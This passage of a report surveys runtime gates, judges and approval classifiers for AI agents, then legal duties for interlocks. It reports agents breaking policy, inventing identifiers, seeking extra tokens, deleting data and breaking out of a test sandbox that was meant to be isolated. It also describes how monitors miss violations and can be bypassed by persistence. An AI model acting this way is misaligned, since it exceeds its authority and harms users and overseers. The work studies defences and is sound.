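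Some rules depend on earlier actions as well as the proposed one. Agent-C, a system built by Kamath and colleagues, enforces such rules, including the shop's policy of identifying customers first. When the model begins to write a call for an order's details, Agent-C checks that an earlier search by email address found a customer, that the order exists, and that it belongs to that customer. Checking ownership requires information from the shop's database, because the record of past calls may not show who owns the order.

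If any check fails, Agent-C makes the model write a different call and lowers the probability that the model will repeat the rejected one. With open models, whose internal probabilities are accessible, Agent-C can do this partway through a call and replace a single value. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all of these probabilities, so Agent-C has to request a whole new call from those models.

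Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With it, both reached 100%. The share of tasks they completed within the rules also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. One simulated customer pressed for a refund to a PayPal account for a credit card purchase. Sonnet tried to issue it, even though its prompt included the policy against this.

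### A second model as judge

An operator can also give the policy to a second language model and have it approve or reject each call. This takes much less preparation than writing rules, and it suits conditions that require judgment. But the judge makes the usual errors of missing violations and blocking permitted calls, and it may also share the first model's blind spots, especially if both are copies of the same model. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer asked to return a camera, and an agent supervised by a judge called DynaGuard disclosed the order details without first verifying the customer's identity.

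*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge with a rule-based gate on the same tasks. The judge, NeMo Guardrails, calls a language model before each action. The rule-based gate is AgentSpec. The table shows the total violations by all four models tested.

| Tasks | No gate | Judge (NeMo) | Rules (AgentSpec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50 tasks) | 93 | 82 | 50 |
| Shop orders (114 tasks) | 71 | 69 | 52 |
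| Files, documents and command lines (43 tasks) | 141 | 98 | 110 |

Rules worked better than the judge for the airline and the shop, where the policies prescribe definite steps. In the shop, the judge made almost no difference. The judge did slightly better on the third set of tasks, possibly because they involve a wider variety of commands, which are harder to anticipate in a rule. Neither gate came close to preventing every violation.

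### What happens after a block

An agent must still finish its task after an interlock blocks one of its actions. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents finished their tasks within the rules. They used τ-bench, which tests agents on 50 tasks with simulated airline customers and 115 with simulated shop customers. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted each task three times in each of three arrangements, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

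In the first arrangement, nothing checked the agent's calls. In the second, the same model also served as a planner and a judge, and the judge looked for general mistakes. In the third, the judge also had the company's policy. If the judge rejected a call, the agent could try again, up to three attempts per turn. Afterwards, a script searched the records for violations, such as changing a booking before identifying the customer. An episode counted as a safe completion if the agent reached the right result without any violation.

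| Model and tasks | Completed, no gate | Completed safely, no gate | Completed, judge with policy | Completed safely, judge with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The best safe completion rate in any arrangement was 5.3%, from the judge without the policy. The agents hardly ever completed a task safely without a gate either, so the low rate can't be blamed on the gate. But the gate turned few unsafe completions into safe ones, and it made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

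The agents' most common violation was using an identifier they had made up. In one ungated episode, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test's database accepted it. GPT-OSS-20B invented identifiers in 93.7% of its shop episodes.

Sah and colleagues report that the judge intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. Yet the policy-informed judge intervened only 157 times in that model's 345 shop episodes, although almost every episode contained an invented identifier. The interception rate probably leaves out most of these inventions. If so, the judge missed far more than 6% of the violations.

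After three rejections in one turn, the software let the last proposal through so that the episode could continue. This is a poor safety design, because an agent can get past the judge just by persisting. It had little effect on the results, though. Only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a judge reached that point. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results counting those episodes as failures, the completion rate changed in only one setting, by 0.3 percentage points. The agents that got stuck had received the same objection all three times.

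Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Reason Less, Verify More*, which used a newer version of the airline tasks. They replaced the judge with four short programs that read the airline's database. Before a cancellation, for example, one program looks up the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The airline's simulated tools accept any properly formed call, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable ticket without getting an error message. Similarly, 78% of the failures by the main model, GPT-4o mini, produced no error message.

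With the gates, GPT-4o mini completed 105 of 250 trials (42.0%), up from 74 (29.6%). A repetition with 750 trials in each condition gave nearly the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%. Blocking helped because a forbidden change to the database made the task fail as well as breaking the policy. If a gate prevented the change, the agent could still find the right answer. It did not always succeed, and on one task it repeatedly triggered the same gate and failed all five attempts.

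Reddy and colleagues also checked whether each block was correct. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the 42 by the gate for baggage charges were. All four gates also fail open, meaning that the call goes ahead if the program crashes. This spares users some false blocks, but it is the opposite of the closed circuit principle on the railways.

The gates did not help with the shop's tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls. Completion fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference small enough to be chance, although a programming error in a gate explains much of it. With the gates, GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% on the airline tasks, but that experiment has been run only once.

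Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, gives a blocked agent a way to proceed. Before acting, the model writes a plan as a flowchart in which each step is a tool call and each branch depends on an earlier result. A program then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that none leads to a dead end. In one example, a plan for cancelling a booking checks when the customer made it but not whether any of the flights have left. The program finds the omission before the agent calls any tools, and the model, which gets up to eight retries, revises the plan.

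While the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the same rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look up the next permitted step in the plan. Soteria can also handle some rules that blocking calls cannot enforce, such as a requirement to read a file back after writing it. It checks that every successful path in the plan includes this step, and checks again at the end of the task.

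He and colleagues tried this on 207 tasks with four models. Averaged over the models and the three sets of tasks, Soteria completed about 47% of tasks without a violation, against about 27% for the best alternative in each case, which is the basis for their claim of 1.7 times the success rate. The monitor recorded no violations. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most in the shop, where its rate of safe completion rose from 46.5% to 90.4%.

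With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4 mini still committed 12 violations on the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. Adding the monitor brought both to zero and raised the safe completion rate from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. On the tasks with files and command lines, Opus finished fewer tasks when actions could be blocked. It finished 30.2% without any gate and 18.6% with Soteria, although only 11.6% of the ungated attempts were both successful and free of violations. Soteria also costs more when an agent has to make a new plan at each turn of a conversation. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 instead of $0.32.

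These three experiments seem to contradict one another because they count different things. Sah and colleagues count any violation in the whole record, including an invented identifier that did no damage. Reddy and colleagues check only the final state of the database, so an agent could skip an identity check and still succeed. He and colleagues appear to count violations of the same formal rules that their monitor enforces, so a working monitor should bring the count to zero whether or not the rules capture the policy. They wrote between 24 and 41 rules for each set of tasks, which took a few hours, and corrected or added some while auditing the results.

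The studies also differ in their checkers and agents. Sah and colleagues used the same small model as agent and judge, and the judge read text, whereas the other two groups used programs that check exact conditions. Opus 4.6 completed 64% of the airline tasks with no gate, more than twice the rate of either small model. An agent that can barely do the job won't do much better after a rejection unless something shows it how to continue. The results suggest that gates work best when they read the actual records, block forbidden changes that the tools would otherwise accept, and give a capable model specific guidance after each block. But these results come from simulated airlines, shops and office tasks, and the people who wrote the gates had usually seen the tasks.

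### Approval prompts and what replaces them

The simplest interlock leaves the decision to the user. Coding agents have usually asked for approval before running a command, which can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of the prompts in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave the figure as 97%.

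A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object when they had something substantial to read. About 62% of them had also, at some point, bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

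Anthropic then tested attention directly by having a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed an obviously dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the firm recorded the answer. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

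A language model acting as an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, though they would be expected to stop about 16 if the two had erred independently. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the person would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make the classifier the default. Still, these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

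Claude Code's classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, doesn't check edits inside the project or any file reads, because the user can reverse the edits and reading changes nothing. Other actions go through a quick first stage that gives a yes-or-no answer and favours blocking. If that stage blocks an action, a second stage reasons through the case more carefully. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the verdict.

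Anthropic reported that, on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate after the second stage could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change, for instance, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

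One of the behaviours that auto mode is meant to block is an agent searching through files for other tokens after a login error. The PocketOS deletion, which happened a month later, began in much the same way. A gate that blocked the search would have stopped the agent before it had the means to delete anything.

Auto mode also responds to repeated blocks differently than Sah and colleagues' software does. It gives an agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions less freedom rather than more. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user, and if no user is available, it ends the run.

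Evidence from everyday use shows the same pattern as the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

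Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, or even the 17% at the start of a session. It makes more sense if people review a whole plan, as the users who rejected 39% of plans did, instead of one command in a long series. Newer models still need some check. In its assessment of Mythos 5, a model from mid-2026, Anthropic found that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

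OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can do most things without permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI reports that sessions now stop for a person about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests, a figure no more informative than the 97% for Claude Code's users. According to OpenAI's documentation, after a refusal the main agent must find a materially safer way or ask the user.

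### An isolated test that was not isolated

These designs rely heavily on the sandbox, because nothing reviews what an agent does inside it. They are safe only if the sandbox is actually closed. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet.

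Unlike PocketOS, which relied on a written rule that nothing enforced, Anthropic's testers relied on a technical barrier, but nobody had verified it. The tests ran normally while the barrier was open, so nothing drew attention to the fault, as with the unconnected emergency stop button at Buncefield. A simple proof test for network isolation is to have a program inside the sandbox try to reach a harmless outside address before the agent starts, and to block the run if the connection succeeds. Someone has to repeat the test after every configuration change and cover every possible route out of the sandbox.

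## What statutes and regulators require of operators

Whether an operator must legally fit an interlock and check that it works depends mostly on the industry. A US stockbroker must apply automatic limits to orders before they reach an exchange, and its chief executive must certify those limits every year. A company that lets an AI agent manage its customer database usually has no such rule.

Some rules specify a device. US workplace law, for instance, requires a revolving drum to have an enclosure "interlocked with the drive mechanism", so that the drum cannot turn unless the enclosure is in place. Other rules specify only a result, such as keeping hands out of the danger zone, and let the operator choose the means. An inspector can quickly check for a specified device, but the rule may still require that device after engineers have invented something better. Rules that specify a result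 go out of date more slowly, but an operator may find out only after an accident that the regulator disagrees with its choice.

The table compares six common duties in four fields. The last column covers AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, whose operators have until at least December 2027 to comply.

| Duty | US factory machines | US chemical plants | US stockbrokers | EU high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
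| Fit an interlock | Usually a result, sometimes a named device | A result | A result, achieved by rejecting orders | A means of stopping the system, which the maker provides |
| Place and set it | A formula for some presses | Good engineering practice | "Appropriate" limits | The maker's instructions |
| Test and maintain it | Weekly tests of many presses | Good engineering practice | A review at least once a year | Monitoring during use |
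| Keep it in service | Isolate the power before bypassing a guard | A written procedure for changes | Deal promptly with any issues | Suspend use if a risk appears |
| Staff and record it | Maintenance records for presses | Training and test records | A written description of the controls | Competent overseers and six months of logs |
| Certify it | Rarely | The employer, every three years | The chief executive, every year | Mostly the maker |

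### Knight Capital and the market access rule

In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or let their customers do so. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, whose trading made up about a tenth of the US market in listed shares, broke almost every part of the rule.

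Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg had run after that, it would have kept sending child orders indefinitely.

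In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace the old Power Peg code, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not normally read these messages, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9.30, seven servers processed customers' orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

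Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost over $460 million getting rid of these positions. Without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, it later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

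The rule's text is in the Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The table matches the rule's paragraphs to the failures the SEC found.

| Paragraph | What it requires | What went wrong at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| (c)(1)(ii) | Reject erroneous or duplicate orders | Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it |
| (c)(1)(i) | Reject orders that would exceed a pre-set limit on credit or capital | Knight had not linked any firm-wide limit to the entry of orders |
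| (b) | Keep a system of controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks | Nobody had to double-check new code, retest old code or disconnect a faulty router |
| (b) | Keep a written description of the controls | The description was incomplete and partly wrong |
| (e)(1) | Review the controls at least once a year | The reviews did not consider that the router itself might fail |
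| (e)(2) | Have the chief executive certify that the controls comply | The certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight had controls, but most of them applied before orders reached the router, where the fault was. One price cap also covered child orders, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including these 212.

Knight's failure to enforce its capital limit automatically probably cost it the most. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it triggered no automatic response. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. At the average rate of growth, Knight would have reached $2 million in about a second. Even a $100 million limit, if enforced automatically, would have stopped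 the router after about 40 seconds and kept losses to around $7 million, assuming they rose in proportion to the position.

The faulty certificate, by contrast, caused no loss. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive believed he was certifying compliance, but still treated it as a violation. It also dated Knight's breaches from July 2011, when the rule took effect, more than a year before the losses. The SEC did not have to prove that the missing controls had harmed anyone, or that Knight knew it was breaking the rule, because a "willful" violation in US securities law requires only that the firm knew what it was doing.

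Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC criticised it for making changes designed only to prevent the same problem from recurring.

The duties that Knight breached still apply. In June 2026 the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposed repealing Rule 611, which generally stops a market from executing an order at a worse price than another market is displaying. Brokers that route orders between exchanges to comply with Rule 611 are exempt from most of Rule 15c3-5, although they must still reject erroneous orders. The proposal's only amendment to Rule 15c3-5 would end this exemption for shares, slightly widening the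 rule's coverage. The repeal was still pending in October, when Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reported that a senior SEC official expected it in the first quarter of 2027.

### Fitting, placing and setting an interlock

A US rule covering most factory machines requires "one or more methods of machine guarding". Employers choose the method, and the rule's examples include barrier guards and electronic safety devices. The drum enclosure is one of the exceptions, where the rule specifies the method. Rules for train control and automatic braking in cars also specify required results, such as preventing collisions between trains, but with unusual precision.

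The federal rule on process safety, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The employer must analyse the hazards of each process, update the analysis at least every five years, and resolve and document the analysis team's recommendations, including any for an interlock. The rule does not require a particular interlock, but the employer must document that its equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". In 2000, OSHA told the standards body ISA that it regarded ISA's standard on safety instrumented systems as an example of such practice. The integrity levels in that standard therefore influence what the law requires, although the rule does not mention them.

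Rule 15c3-5 also describes a result, but it leaves less freedom because it requires the broker to achieve that result "by rejecting orders". An alarm or a monitoring screen is therefore not enough, however attentive the staff are.

A well-built interlock in the wrong place may still break the law. US rules for mechanical presses contain a formula for how far a presence-sensing device must be from the point where the tool closes:

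D = 63 × T

D is the minimum distance in inches, T is the time the press takes to stop in seconds, and 63 inches a second is the assumed speed of a hand. If a press stops in 0.2 seconds, the device must be more than 12.6 inches away. If brake wear lengthens the stopping time to 0.3 seconds, the distance rises to 18.9 inches, and a device placed for the old distance is too close. Where workers feed such a press by hand, the rules therefore also require a monitor that blocks the next stroke once the brake has become too slow for the distance. British regulations instead require guards and protection devices to be at "sufficient distance from the danger zone", which can apply to any machine but doesn't give employers a specific distance to check.

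Rule 15c3-5 does not specify where in a firm's systems the check must be. But the SEC concluded that Knight needed one after its router, immediately before orders left for the market, because the router created new orders. By the same logic, a check on the instructions given to an AI agent doesn't cover the commands the agent later writes.

The rule also lets brokers set their own limits, provided that they are "appropriate". FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers under the SEC's oversight, describes what inspectors have found in its *Market Access Rule*. Some firms had set limits that were unreasonable for their business, and others could not produce documents to justify theirs. Some had left certain types of order out of their price controls. A limit that is too high to block anything can therefore break the rule. Citigroup's London desk had a similar problem when it applied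 hard blocks to single stocks but not to whole baskets.

A broker may buy its controls from a supplier, but the rule requires them to stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". FINRA found firms that had let an exchange or trading platform set their financial limits, or that did not understand how a supplier's tool worked. A broker may hand some of the regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker, provided there is a written contract and a thorough check. The broker may not hand over the financial limits, and it remains responsible for the whole system.

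### Testing it and keeping it in service

For many mechanical presses, US employers must inspect and test the clutch and brake mechanism at least once a week and complete any necessary repairs before using the press again. The process safety rule requires employers to maintain equipment including "controls (including monitoring devices and sensors, alarms, and interlocks)", but sets no fixed interval for tests. Employers must follow manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice on how often to test, and test more often if experience shows a need. Under this rule, an operator whose level gauge keeps sticking, as Buncefield's did, could not justify testing it only once a year on the grounds that the manual recommends yearly tests.

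Flexible test intervals make engineering sense, but they make breaches harder to prove. An inspector can find a missed weekly test by checking the dates, but needs data and expertise to show that a yearly test should have been monthly.

Rule 15c3-5 requires firms to review the effectiveness of their controls at least once a year and to address any issues promptly. Knight's first assessment consisted largely of listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. This would reveal a broken control but not a missing one. Knight's staff disagreed about whether some of the later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to identify them. FINRA recommends checking whether hard blocks trigger and whether the limits would stop an erroneous order in different situations, such as a large order for a rarely traded share. These recommendations are good practice rather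 than binding requirements, but a firm that ignores them may find it harder to call its review reasonable.

Several rules also restrict bypasses. Under OSHA's lockout standard, a worker who has to remove or bypass a guard must normally first cut the machine off from its energy supply and lock it in that state. Push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices do not count as isolation, so opening an interlocked guard is not a substitute for locking out the power. The standard exempts minor tasks that are routine, repetitive and integral to production, if other measures protect the worker effectively. A slow-running mode with the guard open might qualify, but taping over the interlock switch would not. The exception is important because people most often defeat guards to clear faults and make adjustments.

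In US chemical plants, the main protection against careless bypasses is a rule that requires employers to manage change. Before altering a process, employers must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt. The rule's appendix, which is non-binding guidance, mentions changes in alarms and interlocks as examples and advises employers to set and monitor time limits for temporary changes. Most elements of a well-managed bypass therefore already have some basis in US law for plants that the rule covers.

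Brokers can bypass credit and capital limits by raising them. FINRA found firms with no adequate procedure for approving changes to these limits during the day, or for restoring the old limit after a temporary change. Failing to restore a limit is like leaving a machine guard open after a repair.

### Staff, records and certificates

Staff need to know what to do when an interlock acts or fails to act. Knight's technology staff had no such instructions and tried to repair a malfunctioning router while it was live. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The process safety rule requires written procedures that explain the safety systems and their functions, and refresher training at least every three years. For soft blocks on trades, FINRA recommends that staff record why they released each order and that a supervisor separately review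 those reasons.

What a reviewer can find depends on the operator's records. Knight's written description of its controls at first left out one of its main trading groups, and it left out another important desk until July 2012. Reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting the description before they could evaluate the controls. In a chemical plant, the record of each test must give the date, the tester's name, the equipment's serial number, what the tester did and the result. With similar records of every fault in Buncefield's gauge, managers would have seen how often it stuck.

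Some rules also require someone to sign a certificate about the controls. Chief executives of brokers must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. Employers under the process safety rule must certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their own compliance. The argument for such certificates is that senior people ask more questions before they sign. This can fail, as it did at Knight, where eight senior employees signed similar statements before the chief executive signed his. All of them believed that the firm complied, but none noticed that the statements did not certify compliance.

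Certification by an outside body avoids this problem, but employers cannot use what a rule permits if no body offers the certification. Since 1988, US press rules have allowed a presence-sensing device to start the stroke as well as stop it, so the press runs automatically when the worker's hands leave the sensing field. An independent organisation approved by OSHA must first validate the installation. OSHA later found that no organisation had taken on this role, so employers could not lawfully use the system.

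The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive. Makers of most machinery can assess their own products, but they will need an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. An ordinary guard switch does not need this assessment, but a camera system that has learned to recognise people and stops a robot when someone comes near could need it. The wording does not settle whether a network that stops learning before its maker sells it counts as "self-evolving".

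These duties fall on manufacturers, but the law can treat an operator as one. An operator that modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan can take on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected parts if the change creates a hazard that requires new guards and changes to the safety control system. The modification may be digital, such as a software update. Other operators remain subject to national laws on the use of work equipment.

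### The EU's AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring or as safety components in the supply of water or electricity. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products that need an outside assessment, or safety components of such products. The Act calls the maker a "provider" and the organisation using the system a "deployer". It uses "operator" for both, and for importers and distributors.

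Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act rarely comes this close to naming a device. A stop button does not protect against an inattentive overseer, and the Act also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

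Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to use the system according to its instructions and monitor it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. The requirement that overseers have authority is a good one, since an overseer who needs a manager's permission to stop the system may act too late. But Article 26 does not require the deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch.

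The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Most systems already on the market by the new dates will stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, and makers can keep selling an unchanged model. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An operator that buys an older model late in 2027 could therefore avoid Article 26 until the model's design changes significantly.

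The amendment also rewrote the definition of a safety component, which decides whether many systems are high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. The provider determines that purpose. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of "user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience", or of quality control, no longer qualify.

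A maker might therefore try to present a safety feature as a convenience. The amendment limits this by adding that an otherwise excluded system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. For example, software that chooses the fastest path for a robot arm is meant to improve efficiency, but it remains a safety component if an error could swing the arm into a worker. If an error could damage only the goods on the conveyor, the software probably isn't a safety component, because the exception mentions health and safety but not property.

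The amendment goes further for machinery and moves AI out of the Act's main requirements. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act. This spares makers two overlapping sets of rules but may leave a gap for operators. The parts of the AI Act that the new machinery requirements must reflect include Article 14 on oversight but not Article 26, which requires operators to assign trained overseers. A hospital using a high-risk diagnostic system will therefore have that duty under the AI Act, while a factory using a high-risk AI safety component in a press will have it only if the Commission adds it or national workplace law already requires it.

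### What binds the operator of an AI agent today

If a company in the EU gives a general-purpose AI agent access to its email, files and payments, the agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act only when the company uses it for one of the listed purposes. Even then, Article 26 does not yet apply. The company must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. This duty used to aim at a sufficient level of understanding, but since the amendment the company no longer has to guarantee any particular level. No provision of the Act now in force requires an interlock on the agent's payments or deletions.

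One new EU prohibition in effect requires makers of some generative AI systems to build in a block. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market in the EU a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent this. The EU names filters on prompts and outputs as possible measures but prescribes none, so makers can choose how to prevent such output. A deployer breaches the prohibition only if it uses a system for the purpose of producing such material.

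Older laws apply to agents indirectly, because most of them don't depend on who or what made the decision. If an agent sends orders to a US exchange through a broker, the broker must apply the same limits as it would to a human trader's orders and keep control of those limits. This puts the limits outside the agent's control, as engineers would want. If an agent handles the personal data of people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, the ability to restore the data promptly after an incident. A company in PocketOS's position, with its backups on the same volume as its live data, would have trouble showing it had met this standard. But the law would let it choose between better backups, a restricted token and a delay before deletion.

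US laws specific to AI contain little about operators' interlocks. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, mainly requires developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow safety frameworks. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 comes closer, since it covers critical infrastructure, such as power and water facilities, that an AI system controls wholly or partly. As introduced, the bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted version instead requires a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. The policy may well include a means of switching the AI off, but the Act does not expressly require one.

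The most detailed advice on agents, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, is voluntary. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published it in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit the tools and data each agent can reach, to give agents their own identities so their actions are traceable, and to test them before a gradual launch. It also recommends human approval at defined checkpoints, such as before an agent permanently deletes data or makes a payment. An operator that followed this advice would have had several chances to prevent the PocketOS deletion.

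The framework warns that people who approve many requests may stop paying attention, and advises organisations to check regularly whether their oversight still works. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven, which suggests that checking the oversight matters at least as much as requiring approval. If a legislature makes approval compulsory without requiring these checks, operators could comply by showing approval prompts that almost nobody reads.

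## Liability when an interlock is missing, fails or is switched off

An injured person can sue over an interlock even where no statute required one. The argument depends on whether the interlock was missing, failed or was switched off.

### When there was no interlock

In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter after a mild forecast that morning, and an evening broadcast predicted worse. The Hooper and the Montrose received neither forecast. Their masters had brought their own radios, but these weren't working, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

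Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could say it had followed common practice. In *The Tj Hooper*, the federal appeals judge Learned Hand rejected this defence (Hand, 1932). He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A radio was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and the only way for a tug to learn of some dangers. Hand gave no weight to a statute that already required transmitters for calling help, because a receiver had a different purpose.

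A radio only delivers a warning, so the court also had to find that the masters would have heeded it. The Montrose's master testified that he would have gone into shelter. A claimant who blames a missing interlock often doesn't have to prove how the user would have responded, because an interlock acts regardless of what the user decides. In those cases, the claimant need only show that the condition that triggers the interlock would have been met in time.

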